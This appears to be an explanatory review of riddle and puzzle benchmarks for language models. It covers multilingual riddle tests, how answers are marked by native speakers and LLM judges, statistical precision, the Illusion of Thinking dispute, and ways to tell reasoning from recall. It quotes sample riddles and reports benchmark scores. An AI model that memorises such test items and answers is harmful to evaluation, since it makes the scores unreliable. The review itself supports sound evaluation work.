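The researchers tested 28 combinations of model and settings. They gave each one every riddle once, in the riddle's original language, with a prompt that named the community and the topic. The main results cover the 57 communities where native speakers had marked answers.

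Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 79.4%, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 76.3% and Claude Opus 4.7, in thinking mode, at 66.0%. The best open model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 63.8%, and most of the others scored below 40%. Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra were tested only on a crossword version.

Scores vary widely between communities. No model got more than 22% of the riddles right in Lumasaba or in Mongondow, a language of Indonesia. Of the eight communities with the hardest riddles, six are in Africa and two are in Indonesia. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 43% on those eight and GPT-5.5 averaged 39%. Even the median model scored 73% on riddles from the United States.

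Accuracy rises with the number of pages in each language in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web:

| Pages in the archive | Accuracy over all models |
|---|---|
| 10 million or more | 37.0% |
| 100,000 to 10 million | 30.8% |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 18.0% |
| Fewer than 10,000 | 12.7% |

Nguyen and colleagues also estimated the effect with a statistical model that accounts for differences between language models and for riddle features such as length. The odds of a correct answer were 0.10 times as high in the third group as in the first, and 0.04 times as high in the last. A language model with a 50% chance of solving a riddle from the first group would thus have about a 9% chance on a comparable riddle from the third and a 4% chance on one from the last. These estimates are rough, and the 95% confidence interval for the third group corresponds to a chance of between 2% and 32%.

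Web text could help a model by teaching it the language or by teaching it the facts, and this trend does not distinguish between the two effects. Knowing the language was also an advantage in Khouja and colleagues' linguistics problems.

Communities that share a language and script make a better comparison, since a model that can read one community's riddles can probably read the other's. Models' scores still differ by 5 to 26 points between such communities. Models averaged 46.3% on Chinese riddles from Singapore and 28.5% on those from China, although China presumably produces far more of the Chinese text on the web. Reading ability can't explain this gap, but the choice of writers might. Two people wrote the riddles from Singapore and seven wrote those from China, and the two groups may have had different ideas of how hard a riddle should be.

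The same doubt applies to individual communities. The Lumasaba and Mongondow riddles each had a single writer, so they may be hard because of the culture or because of the writer. The Japanese and Malay riddles, which are among the easiest, also had a single writer each. The trend across 57 communities is therefore more reliable than any one community's score.

Leaving aside differences between models, the researchers attribute about 60% of the variation in difficulty to the individual riddle, 24% to the language, 13% to the community within a language and 2% to the topic. In about a third of the riddles, the English version of the answer includes a very rare word, often a local term. The odds of solving these riddles were roughly half those for riddles with common answers.

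### Thinking mode and web search

Thinking mode raised Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy by 6.3 points, and a high reasoning setting raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's by 5.0. These gains are ambiguous because more reasoning may help a model combine clues, but it may also help it recall a fact it would otherwise have missed.

Web search lowered GPT-5.5's accuracy by 11.8 points, which suggests that missing facts were not the main problem. Nguyen and colleagues looked at riddles that the model solved without search but failed with it, and for which a native speaker had classified the error. In 39% of these cases, the model gave the right kind of answer but the wrong specific one, and in 25% it made something up or gave an irrelevant answer.

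Search may strengthen obvious associations. A Swahili riddle from Kenya asks for the "home of the Lunatic Express", a nickname for the Uganda Railway. The answer is the Railway Museum in Nairobi, but several models answered with the railway itself. A search for the nickname would presumably return many pages about the railway, and a model that relies on them can easily fail to account for the word "home".

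This is the study's best sign that models misread clues in addition to lacking facts. But only one model ran with search, and writers were instructed to produce riddles that take more than one lookup. The result does not show that a model would fail if given the right fact.

### The same riddles in English

Nguyen and colleagues tested how much of the difficulty comes from language by giving five models English translations of riddles from five of the hardest communities: Buginese (another language of Indonesia), Lumasaba, Mongondow, Sudanese Arabic and Yoruba. They left out 41 translations that contained the answer, such as "I am the art of making pottery", and kept 458 riddles. Accuracy rose from 22.1% in the original languages to 32.4% in English, a gain of 10.3 points (95% confidence interval 7.6 to 13.0).

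The same models score about 69% on riddles in the languages with the most web text, which is about 47 points above the original 22.1%. Translation closed 10.3 points of that gap, or about a fifth.

That fraction is only approximate. Translation can remove clues, because wordplay rarely survives it and some concepts have no English name. This would make the language barrier look smaller than it is. Translation can also make a riddle easier by explaining a local term. Native speakers marked many of the original answers, but only simple rules and two language models marked the English ones. The 69% also comes from different riddles, which may be easier.

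The gains also varied by language, with accuracy rising by 14 to 18 points for Buginese, Lumasaba and Yoruba, by about 6 for Mongondow and not at all for Sudanese Arabic. One Sudanese riddle asks for the woman whose nickname was "the Gazelle of Al-Masalma". The answer, Aziza Adam Mandil, can't be worked out by reasoning in either Arabic or English, so missing knowledge is the natural explanation for wrong answers to riddles like this one.

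Other failures are harder to interpret. A riddle in Konkani, a language of India, describes a layered sweet that people make at Christmas. The answer is *bebinca*, a layered pudding from Goa, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 answered *kuswar*, the platter of Christmas sweets that includes it. The models may have lacked information about *bebinca*, or they may have had it and failed to use the word "layers".

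A simple formula shows why the English scores can't settle the matter. Let *k* be the share of riddles for which a model knows the necessary facts, and *c* the share of those that it goes on to solve. If it never solves a riddle without knowing the facts, its score is

A = kc

A model would score 32.4% if it knew the facts for 36% of the riddles and solved 90% of those. It would get the same score if it knew the facts for 90% but solved only 36% of those because it misread the clues or failed to combine them.

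Asking models for the facts directly would help to separate missing facts from misread clues. Nguyen and colleagues contrast their German riddle with the plain question "What is 9 November called in Germany?" A model that answers the plain question but fails the riddle has the fact but did not work out the answer from the clues. The translation test has no such plain questions. The researchers acknowledge that final answers can't distinguish the two kinds of failure. They also conclude that much of what models lack seems to be content from the communities, which may be true, but the test does not establish it.

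The prompt told the models to answer "I don't know" when they did not know, but they did so in only 0.8% of the answers marked by rules or by native speakers.

### Two sets of Bangla riddles

Bangla (Bengali) has two riddle tests, drawn from different sources. For *Can LLMs Solve My Grandma's Riddle?*, Sayeedi, Sayeedi and colleagues (2025) photographed the pages of three printed books and extracted 1,244 traditional riddles. In one riddle, a parrot comes out of the forest wearing a golden crown, and the answer is a pineapple. These riddles may well be on the web too.

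The best of the nine models tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash, got 29.1% of the riddles right when it had to supply the answer and 56.3% when it chose from four options. The human baseline on the multiple-choice version was 83%, based on three undergraduates, all native speakers, who each answered 100 randomly chosen riddles without looking anything up.

Gemini's reported multiple-choice score of 56.33% cannot cover all 1,244 riddles, because 700 correct answers would give 56.27% and 701 would give 56.35%. The score matches 169 correct out of 300, so the model probably answered a smaller sample. The standard error would then be about 3 points, still much smaller than the 27-point gap.

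Multiple-choice options raised Gemini's score by more than lucky guesses would explain. Without options, it solved 29.1% of the riddles. With them it scored 56.3%, which means it must have worked out about 42% if it guessed blindly on the rest. It may have recognised answers that it could not find without the options, or ruled out weak ones.

Two further tasks test how models handle clues. In the first, the model has to say what a misleading word stands for. One riddle describes something that has hands but no feet, has a split chest, and swallows a person. The answer is a shirt, so "hands" means sleeves. Gemini chose the right meaning 67.7% of the time, but the options may have helped here too, since "sleeve of a shirt" gives away the answer. In the second task, the model receives the answer and explains why it fits. Gemini averaged 8.7 out of 10, although Gemini was also the judge. These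 scores suggest that the model often understands a metaphor once someone points to it, and that finding the answer is harder.

The other test, *BengaliFig*, has 435 riddles from blogs, forums and digital archives. GPT-5 scored 82.3% on its multiple-choice questions and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 79.8%. No model took both tests, and the wrong options came from different procedures, so the higher scores on *BengaliFig* can't be confidently attributed to its riddles already being on the web.

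The labels for each riddle in *BengaliFig* include its type of trap and its cultural depth. A language model proposed the labels, and native speakers accepted or corrected them. The traps include misleading literal readings, tricks of language and old-fashioned references. The trap labels are of little use for understanding the models, because 358 of the 435 riddles are labelled as having a misleading literal reading.

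Each riddle's cultural depth is either universal or culture-specific. Eight models averaged 71.4% on the 150 universal riddles and 61.4% on the 285 culture-specific ones. GPT-5's gap was smaller (86.0% against 80.4%) and could be noise. But "culture-specific" covers both knowledge of the language and knowledge of the culture, which need to be separated. One such riddle asks for a three-letter country that is good to eat if you cut out its belly. The answer is *Assam*, which has three letters in Bengali and becomes the word for mango without the middle one. Another asks what time a clock will show after a horse walks over it. The answer is twelve, because Bengali speakers say it is "twelve o'clock" for something that is ruined. Both riddles require a good knowledge of Bengali but little knowledge of Bengali life.

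The test also contains an unintended cue. The text of 28 riddles states how many letters the answer has, and in each of these at least one wrong option has a different number, so a solver who counts letters can rule it out. GPT-5 got 85.7% of these riddles right and GPT-4.1 got 60.7%, but none of the other six models did better than 42.9%. Perhaps those six could not count Bengali letters, each of which stands for roughly a syllable. *BengaliFig* has no human baseline because too few volunteers signed up.

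### Seven Indian languages and seven kinds of prompt

P M and colleagues collected 96 traditional riddles in each of seven Indian languages and tested five models. They also used Gemini models to rewrite each riddle with the same logic but a different subject, and native speakers picked the best versions. For example, the Hindi riddle about the map became one about a photograph, described as a thing that has people but no life and space but no measurement.

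The researchers then compared seven kinds of prompt. One had no examples. The others included two or four example riddles, which were either random, similar in meaning to the test riddle, or rewritten versions. Here are Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores for two of the seven:

| Language | No examples | Four rewritten versions |
|---|---|---|
| Gujarati | 57.3% | 49.0% |
| Tamil | 56.3% | 45.8% |
| Hindi | 45.8% | 41.7% |
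| Malayalam | 42.7% | 43.8% |
| Bengali | 41.7% | 43.8% |
| Telugu | 26.0% | 21.9% |
| Kannada | 20.8% | 22.9% |
| Average | 41.5% | 38.4% |

No kind of prompt helped much. Across all models and languages, accuracy was 21.5% with no examples and 23.2% with four random ones. Rewritten versions of a riddle also helped little, even though they demonstrate its logic. This suggests that lacking a pattern to follow was not the models' main problem, though an example whose answer is "photograph" could also lead a model away from the correct answer, "map".

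With 96 riddles per language, the gap in scores between Gujarati and Kannada is far too large to be chance. P M and colleagues suggest that the differences between languages reflect training data, but the Kannada riddles may be harder, because each language has its own riddles and nobody tested people on them. An answer also had to match the reference, which lowers scores in languages where a correct answer can take many forms.

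The rewritten riddles served only as examples in prompts, not as test items to compare with the originals, so the scores do not show how many of the traditional riddles the models had memorised.

### Catalan, Hungarian and MultiNRC

Vinclat is a Catalan word game that, unusually, has two separate steps. The solver first works out a keyword from each of four hints, then finds what links the keywords, knowing only how many letters the solution has. For example, the keywords "queen", "Egypt", "milk" and "snake" lead to Cleopatra. Some hints need local knowledge, such as "the daughter of patience", which leads to "science" because a Catalan proverb calls patience the mother of science.

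Pàmies, Aula-Blasco and colleagues (2026), in *Vinclat*, turned 1,000 of these puzzles into a test. They consider the risk of contamination negligible, because the game's website published one puzzle a day and has since removed them all. A web crawler could still have saved some of them, but the scores are too low to suggest widespread recall. With thinking mode off, no model averaged more than 10%. Thinking raised Qwen3-32B's score from 1.8% to 6.1%. Scoring depends only on the final solution, not the keywords, so the results don't show which of the two steps went wrong.

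Three native speakers with university degrees tried 300 of the puzzles. One worked without the internet, one had full access and the third had access for half of the puzzles. They solved 50% offline and 71% online, mainly because they skipped fewer puzzles when they could search. Web access therefore raised people's score by 21 points, while it lowered GPT-5.5's score on *CulturalRiddles* by almost 12. The two sets of puzzles differ, but the contrast fits the idea that a solver has to know what to look for before a search can supply the missing fact.

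MultiNRC is a set of 1,055 reasoning questions that native speakers wrote in three languages. According to Nguyen and colleagues, 258 of them are riddles or wordplay, and no model answered more than half of the whole set correctly. They cite no human score for the set.

*CulturalRiddles* grew out of a set of Hungarian riddles by one of its co-authors, Károly Boczka. An article in The Recursive, a news site, gives the builder's account of what appears to be the same project. Models scored between 80% and 100% for the quality of their Hungarian, but averaged only 48% for factual accuracy on 100 riddles when tested through the developers' programming interfaces. A middle-aged Hungarian solved 95% of the riddles. Poor command of the language is therefore an unlikely explanation for the models' low accuracy here. In 600 answers, they confidently made something up 193 times and admitted uncertainty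 12 times.

### How many people stand behind the human scores

The human baselines for these tests come from very few people:

| Riddles | Human score | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Bangla, from books | 83% | Three undergraduates, 100 riddles each |
| Catalan, offline | 50% | Two graduates, 450 attempts between them |
| Catalan, online | 71% | Two graduates, 450 attempts between them |
| Hungarian | 95% | One person, 100 riddles |
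| *BengaliFig*, the seven Indian languages, *CulturalRiddles* | None | |

One person solving 95 of 100 riddles shows that the riddles can be solved, but another Hungarian of a different age or education might solve far fewer. Hu and colleagues, by comparison, used more than 100 native speakers for their Chinese sayings.

The lack of a human baseline matters most for *CulturalRiddles*. A fair baseline would test people only on riddles from their own community. It might be well below 100%, since 26% of the writers surveyed thought their riddles relied mostly on regional or local knowledge. Without it, it is unclear whether Gemini 3.1 Pro's 79.4% is better or worse than a typical community member would score. In Lumasaba and Mongondow, a low human score would mean that the riddles are obscure even to people who grew up with the language.

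## How answers are marked and compared with people's

Both people's and models' scores also depend on how the answers are marked. Riddles are harder to mark than most questions because a good answer often differs from the one in the key. One riddle that Nguyen and colleagues collected in Luxembourg reads "The black party". The answer in the key is "CSV", the initials of the Christian Social People's Party, but a model that writes out the party's full name has also solved the riddle.

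A puzzle can also have several solutions. Sharma and colleagues estimate that about 5% of the puzzles on Puzzling Stack Exchange do, but the person who posts a puzzle can accept only one reply. A model could therefore give a correct answer and be marked wrong on about 13 of the 255 puzzles in their sample.

The opposite problem is a correct answer with a wrong explanation. A model might answer the riddle about "the German 9/11" with *Schicksalstag* but explain that terrorists attacked Germany on 11 September. A marker who checks only the word will accept this. Sharma and colleagues instruct their marking model not to grade the reasoning, so their scores count any such answers as correct.

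### What exact match misses

The method that takes the least effort is *exact match*, which accepts an answer only if it equals the reference answer after some simple clean-up. Nguyen and colleagues ignore only capitalisation. Sharma and colleagues also remove punctuation and phrases such as "the answer is", and treat "forty-two" as 42 and 1/2 as 0.5. Even so, exact match identified only 45% to 60% of the answers they finally accepted, depending on the model. By exact match alone, their nine models would have scored 16.9% to 42.8% instead of 28.3% to 74.8%.

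In *CulturalRiddles*, exact match missed about 47% of the answers that Nguyen and colleagues finally accepted. Fuller marking raised accuracy by 64% for the model that gained least, so exact match had found about 61% of that model's correct answers. Leaving aside one very small model, the largest gain was 166%, so exact match had found only 38% of that model's correct answers. Weaker models generally gained more, so exact match can exaggerate how far they are behind the best ones. Fuller marking also changed the ranking, moving Claude Opus 4.7 in thinking mode from fifth to third.

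### Native speakers and a pair of judges

Nguyen and colleagues marked 170,520 answers in three stages. They first used simple rules to mark 19% of them, accepting exact matches, rejecting empty replies and giving "I don't know" its own mark. Native speakers then marked the ten most common remaining answers to each riddle, and more if they wished, without seeing which model had written them. Because models often give the same answer, their 68,067 marks covered 59% of all answers. Two language models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, judged the rest. Each of these answers counted only if both models gave it the same mark, which left 1.8% of the answers out of the scores.

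To check the judges, the researchers compared them with native speakers, using a measure of agreement called *Cohen's kappa*. Let *a* be the share of answers on which two markers agree and *c* the share on which they would agree by chance. Then

κ = (a − c)/(1 − c)

Two native speakers had a kappa of 0.80 when marking whether answers were correct, and each judge had a kappa of 0.79 to 0.81 with a native speaker. Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance, as a share of the most it could. For example, two markers who each accept 30% of the answers would agree on 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 58% of them by chance. If they agree on 91.6%, kappa is (0.916 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58) = 0.80.

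By this measure a judge is about as good as a second native speaker. But the two judges share about two thirds of their errors, so requiring them to agree catches only the other third. They were too lenient with the strongest models, and both accepted 9.0% of the Gemini 3.1 Pro answers that native speakers had rejected. One judge is a Gemini model and may favour its own family, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the DeepSeek judge accepted the same answers and both judges also accepted 6.9% of the GPT-5.5 answers that native speakers had rejected. Wrong answers from strong models may be more plausible than those from weaker ones.

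The judges were also too strict with unexpected answers. Each judge rejected 25% to 29% of the answers that native speakers had labelled valid but different from the reference, compared with about 5% of those labelled simply correct. Exact match also marks such answers wrong, so replacing it with a judge corrects only some of its errors.

Agreement also varied by community, with kappa between judges and native speakers ranging from 0.65 for Swahili to 0.98 for Belarusian and Catalan. Native speakers sometimes disagreed with each other too, and their kappa for Ukrainian was only 0.59. When the two judges disagreed about whether an answer was correct, two native speakers disagreed 27% of the time, compared with about 3% when the judges agreed. Disagreement between judges is therefore a useful sign that an answer needs a closer look.

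### Changing the judge or the answer key

Sharma and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge for their main scores and repeated the marking with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each pair of judges agreed on 95% to 97% of the answers that exact match had not settled. No model's score moved by more than 1.6 points, and the only change in the ranking was a swap between two models 0.6 points apart. No judge favoured its own company's models by as much as a point.

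Weaker models were worse judges. When marking answers from smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B was 14 points more lenient than Opus 4.8, and Qwen3 14B was 8 points stricter.

Sharma and colleagues checked the strong judges against each other, not against people. The judges of *CulturalRiddles* shared many errors, so 96% agreement does not mean that 96% of the marks are right.

The answer key mattered slightly more than the choice among strong judges did. Forum users hide solutions in passages that readers must click to see, and the researchers first built the key by copying the first hidden passage of each accepted reply. In replies with several hidden passages, the first was a step in the reasoning rather than the final answer about 10% of the time. One entry in the key was "B and A in a Bacon cipher", but the solution, TRON, came three passages later. The researchers then had Opus 4.8 extract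 the final answers. A person checked 50 of them, found 46 correct, corrected two and could not verify the other two.

The new key lowered Opus 5.5's score from 68.9% to 66.1% and GPT-6.1 Sol's from 76.0% to 74.8%. Because the old key gave only a fragment as the reference, the judge had accepted incomplete answers to puzzles with several parts. The old key had also allowed more favouritism. Opus 4.8 favoured Anthropic's models by 1.4 points with the old key and by 0.3 with the new one. These effects might have been larger if the judge had not also seen the full accepted reply.

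### Puzzles that never got an answer

Sharma and colleagues stopped any attempt after 600 seconds and left unfinished puzzles out of the score. Models tend to run out of time on the puzzles they find hardest, so this inflates slow models' scores. When they reran some of the unfinished puzzles, Kimi K3's score fell from 65.0% to 62.9% and Grok 4.7's from 55.0% to 50.6%, both marked with the old answer key. Those figures imply that Kimi K3 solved about 3 of its 12 recovered puzzles and Grok 4.7 about 4 of its 26.

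Some puzzles still had no result after the reruns, because of time limits or technical errors. The last column below shows what the final scores would be if each of them counted as a failure:

| Model | Puzzles without a result | Score without them | Score if they count as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 5 | 74.8% | 73.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1 | 66.1% | 65.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23 | 62.9% | 57.3% |
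| Kimi K3 | 26 | 60.7% | 54.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 20 | 51.1% | 47.1% |

GPT-5.6 Sol moves from fifth place to third without solving anything more. The stricter count is not clearly fairer, because a broken connection has nothing to do with a model's reasoning, and a model that needs eleven minutes may still reason well.

### How precise a score is

Even if every answer is marked correctly, the score has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of puzzles solved and n is the number of puzzles. For a model that solves 70% of 255 puzzles, this is √(0.7 × 0.3/255) = 0.029, or 2.9 percentage points. The model's accuracy on puzzles of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from 64% to 76%.

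When two models take the same test, a tester can compare them more precisely by looking only at the puzzles on which they differ. In Sharma and colleagues' test, all nine models gave a result on 193 of the 255 puzzles. GPT-6.1 Sol solved 21 of these that Opus 5.5 failed, and Opus 5.5 solved 12 that GPT-6.1 Sol failed. GPT-6.1 Sol therefore leads by 9 puzzles, or 4.7 points, with a standard error of about √(21 + 12)/193, or 3.0 points. Treating the two scores as unrelated would give a standard error of 4.4 points. The lead on the 193 puzzles could still be due to chance, though over all 255 it is 8.7 points.

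Running the same puzzles repeatedly, as Fascendini and colleagues did with ten runs of 30 riddles, is no substitute for using more puzzles. For a model that scores 50%, treating the 300 answers as independent gives a standard error of √(0.25/300), or 2.9 points. But if the model answers each riddle the same way every time, nine of the ten runs add no information, and the standard error is √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points. *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for comparing test results, warns that the correct standard error can be more than three times the usual one, and credits the method to Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024).

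Most models fall between these extremes. Let *W* be the average variance of a model's result on one puzzle from run to run, and *B* the variance between puzzles in its chance of success. Together they make up p(1 − p), and with *k* runs of *n* puzzles

SE = √(B/n + W/(nk))

Repeating a test reduces only the part of the error that comes from results varying between runs on the same puzzle. GPT-6.1 Sol was run on *PUZZLING-BENCH* twice, once with hints and once without. It solved about 79% of the 209 puzzles that had no hints, so the total variance per puzzle, p(1 − p), is 0.166. About a tenth of those results changed between runs. Two runs disagree with probability 2*W*, where *W* is the variance between runs, so *W* is about 0.050. That leaves about 0.116 for *B*, the variance between puzzles. The standard error of one run is then 2.8 points. More runs on the same puzzles could reduce it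 to 2.4 points at best, whereas one run on twice as many puzzles would reduce it to 2.0.

### When a human score is comparable

The same reasoning applies to people. SimpleBench's human baseline comes from nine people, and asking them more questions would not make up for the small sample. A baseline also needs a description of who took part, because scores from three experts and scores from a hundred passers-by measure different kinds of human performance.

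Test makers seldom describe the conditions under which people took their tests. *HumanVQA* (2026) checked 101 reports on tests that combine images and text. Only 49 gave a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, asks for the number of participants, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them, what resources they could use, and any differences between their test and the models'. Reports on riddle tests could include the same details.

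These conditions can matter more than the gap between people and models. In both the Catalan word puzzles and the board game Concept, people's scores differed by more than 20 points, depending on internet access in the first and the limit of ten guesses in the second. A model's limits on time, length and number of attempts need the same attention.

Prior knowledge is harder to equalise. Fascendini and colleagues dropped the trials in which a person already knew the riddle, but kept all the riddles for the models, some of which could recite more than 40% of them. This is a fair way to compare how many correct answers people and models give. To compare how well they reason, the tester should also drop the riddles a model can recite, although some memorised ones would remain.

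For a fair comparison, people and models also need to see the same prompt. Nguyen and colleagues' prompt names the community and the topic, so a person who saw only the riddle would have less information than the model. Markers also need to apply the same standard to both, because lenient marking raised people's score on genuine riddles by about 14 points.

### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

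A model can appear to fail at reasoning when the length of its answer is limited or the puzzle has no solution. This led to a public dispute in 2025 over a paper from Apple. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested models on puzzles that could be made larger step by step. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of *n* disks from one peg to another using a third, moving one disk at a time and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for 5 disks and 255 for 8. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there.

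Models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 had to write out every move, and a program checked the moves. Beyond a certain puzzle size, the models' accuracy fell to nearly zero. Near that size they also began to write less reasoning, although the length limit allowed more. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason about such problems.

Claude Opus wrote most of the best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025). In *Bluesky Thread*, Kellogg (2025) quotes Lawsen as saying it was meant as "obvious satire", and the AI critic Marcus calls it an error-ridden joke in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*. Even so, some of its points were correct.

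**Unsolvable puzzles.** Lawsen pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people. Shojaee and colleagues had tested models on such puzzles and counted their answers as failures. The criticism was correct, and they removed the unsolvable puzzles. They replied that the models mostly failed from three pairs onwards, although the three-pair puzzle can be solved in only 11 moves.

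That reply is right about the models tested, but not every model had the weakness. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable versions of the puzzle. The model had little trouble with small puzzles with a two-person boat, and with a four-person boat it reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs, which take up to 200 moves. It struggled most with five pairs and a three-person boat, so a puzzle's size was a poor guide to its difficulty.

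Lawsen also argued that the models reached their output limits before they could finish writing their Tower of Hanoi solutions. The first version of the comment assumed that a model rewrites the whole list of moves at every step, which would exhaust a limit of 64,000 tokens after 6 or 7 disks. Readers objected that the models don't do this. At about 10 tokens per move, a solution for 12 disks needs some 41,000 tokens and one for 13 needs 82,000, so the limit rules out only puzzles with 13 or more disks. Shojaee and colleagues dropped those sizes.

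The limit can't explain why accuracy collapsed at around 8 disks, and Lawsen came to accept this. He then suggested that models stop early on purpose, and cited a reply that broke off "to avoid making this too long". But a model that stops early should leave a list of moves that is correct but unfinished. According to the revised version of *The Illusion of Thinking*, the first wrong move with 8 disks typically came at around move 40 of 255.

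Two later experiments also avoided the limit. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) used at most 8 disks and allowed 30,000 tokens. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini for only a few moves at a time, and it still failed at about 8 disks and above. They ran only ten trials per puzzle size, and one wrong move still made the whole solution count as wrong.

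A solver that gets each token right 99.99% of the time has a 37% chance of writing 10,000 tokens without an error. Lawsen used this calculation to show how heavily the marking penalises long answers. Shojaee and colleagues responded by setting DeepSeek-R1's temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each token, to zero. Its accuracy then collapsed at 8 disks instead of 9. This rules out random choice as the cause, but a model can still make mistakes when it always picks the most likely token.

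The results imply that slips become more frequent as the puzzle grows, perhaps because there is more to keep track of. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with 5 disks. If that means 95% of its 31-move solutions were right, a constant rate of slips per move would make about 66% of its 255-move solutions right with 8 disks (0.95^(255/31)). But almost none of the solutions it tried out in its reasoning were right with 8 or more disks.

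In a third puzzle, Blocks World, the prompt asked for the shortest sequence of moves, but the checking program accepted any valid sequence. The shortest is generally far harder to find, so a model that followed the instruction had to do more work than the marking required. Lawsen did not test how many failures this mismatch caused.

Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, instead of a list of moves. Most of the answers were right, though Lawsen ran too few trials for a precise figure. Shojaee and colleagues replied that such programs are probably in the training data, so a correct one may be item recall. A correct program shows that the model can produce the method, but not whether it could have worked the method out.

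Shojaee and colleagues' own results suggest that finding the method was not the main obstacle. When they put the full procedure in the prompt, the models still failed at about the same number of disks, and the same happened with a less familiar puzzle about jumping checkers. The researchers treat this as a weakness in following logical steps. *LEAD* (2026), which uses the same two puzzles, also attributes many failures on long tasks to errors in carrying out a plan rather than an inability to make one. A marker who checks only whether the whole list of moves is right cannot tell these two kinds of failure apart.

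## How to build a test that tells reasoning from recall

Fair marking can establish that an answer is right, but the model may still have remembered it. To find out, a tester has to choose puzzles and comparisons that rule out other explanations. No single choice rules out all of them:

| Design choice | What it helps to rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Newly written items | Item recall | Template recall, surface cues |
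| Private items and answers | Item recall by later models | Recall of puzzles that were already public |
| Dated items, regularly renewed | Item recall by models with earlier cutoffs | Template recall, changes in difficulty |
| Puzzles generated by program | Item recall | Shortcuts learned from similar puzzles |
| Authors from the community tested | Outsiders' mistakes and clumsy translation | Facts the model never learned |
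| Matched pairs | Differences between unrelated sets of puzzles | Difficulty that the change itself adds |
| Trick-free controls | A habit of always giving a trick answer | A suspicion that the asker misquoted the riddle |
| Hint ablations | Failure for lack of one fact or idea | Hints that trigger recall or give the answer away |
| Partial-input tests | Answers that don't depend on the hidden part | Cues that need both parts |
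| Grading the written reasoning | Right answers with wrong explanations | Memorised explanations |

### Keeping puzzles out of the training data

New puzzles take a lot of work. *CulturalRiddles* took 167 volunteers and six months. A tester also has to try new puzzles on people, because a model's low score may only mean that the new puzzles are harder than the old ones. Writers also reuse familiar tricks, as the students who wrote new Chinese sayings did, so new wording does not guarantee a new idea.

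Keeping the puzzles private delays leaks, but it prevents outsiders from finding mistakes. Because Apple's researchers had described their River Crossing puzzles in public, Lawsen could point out that some had no solution. A compromise is to publish a sample. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind published 112 of the new exam's 544 prompts and kept the other 432 private. If later models improve much more on the public prompts than on the private ones, the public ones have probably leaked.

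A test that relies on dated puzzles needs a steady supply of new ones. Suppose a model solves about half of the new puzzles, and the old set is large enough that its error hardly matters. With 56 new puzzles, as in *PUZZLING-BENCH*, the standard error is about 7 points, so a tester would usually miss a real drop of 10 points between the old puzzles and the new. With 200, the standard error is 3.5 points, and the tester would detect such a drop about four times in five. The forum that supplied the 56 puzzles took two months to produce them, so 200 would take about seven months. By then, developers will have released models with later training cutoffs.

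A program can produce thousands of puzzles in seconds, each with a known answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* cites work that replaced a fixed set of school maths problems with many controlled variants for this reason. These tests are narrower, because a program can generate knights-and-knaves puzzles more easily than good riddles. Training on one type of puzzle can also make a model better at that type, as it did for GPT-4o-mini after 10,000 knights-and-knaves puzzles.

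Recruiting riddle writers from each community tested is slow, and each community needs several so that its score does not depend on one writer's taste. Testing people from the same community, and asking the model plain questions about the facts each riddle requires, would add work but make low scores easier to interpret.

### Comparing versions of the same puzzle

When a test compares two separate sets of puzzles, a gap in scores could come from differences between the tasks. *MemoReason* (2026) makes this criticism of earlier tests that compared questions about invented facts with different questions about real ones. Matched pairs avoid this problem and also let a tester check whether a wrong answer to the new question is the right answer to the old one.

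The main difficulty is testing people, because someone who has just solved one version of a riddle has an unfair advantage on the other. A model can take both versions in separate conversations, but with people a tester needs a separate group for each version, or must give each person some riddles in one version and different riddles in the other.

Trick-free controls add easy items that barely separate good solvers, and the tester must report the control score separately because averaging it with the score on the trick puzzles can hide opposite errors. Hint ablations need at least three runs, one with a real hint, one with an irrelevant hint and one with no hint. They also need many puzzles, because about a tenth of results on the forum puzzles changed between runs with the same prompt.

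Partial-input tests are easy to build because nobody has to write new questions. They can expose recall as well as reliance on surface cues. *LogitTrace* (2025) describes a model that received only a few keywords from a problem, yet gave the correct answer with a full derivation. The paper takes this as a sign of direct recall, which is plausible unless the keywords were enough to reconstruct the problem. If the model did recall the answer, a derivation that looks complete is not good evidence of reasoning.

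### Does written reasoning show how a model got its answer?

*Measuring AI Reasoning* argues that testers should grade a model's reasoning steps as well as its answer, and distinguishes between validity and faithfulness. Written reasoning is *valid* if each step is correct and the steps fit together, and *faithful* if it reflects what the model relied on to reach its answer. A memorised explanation of a riddle can be valid, so only faithfulness could show that the model reasoned.

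A simple test of faithfulness is to change a reasoning step that should matter and see whether the answer changes. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes four related checks from earlier research. A tester can ask for the answer without any reasoning, insert a mistake, rephrase the reasoning, or replace it with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same with filler, the model didn't need the written steps. Inserted mistakes are harder to interpret, because a model that keeps its answer may have ignored the reasoning or may have noticed and corrected the mistake.

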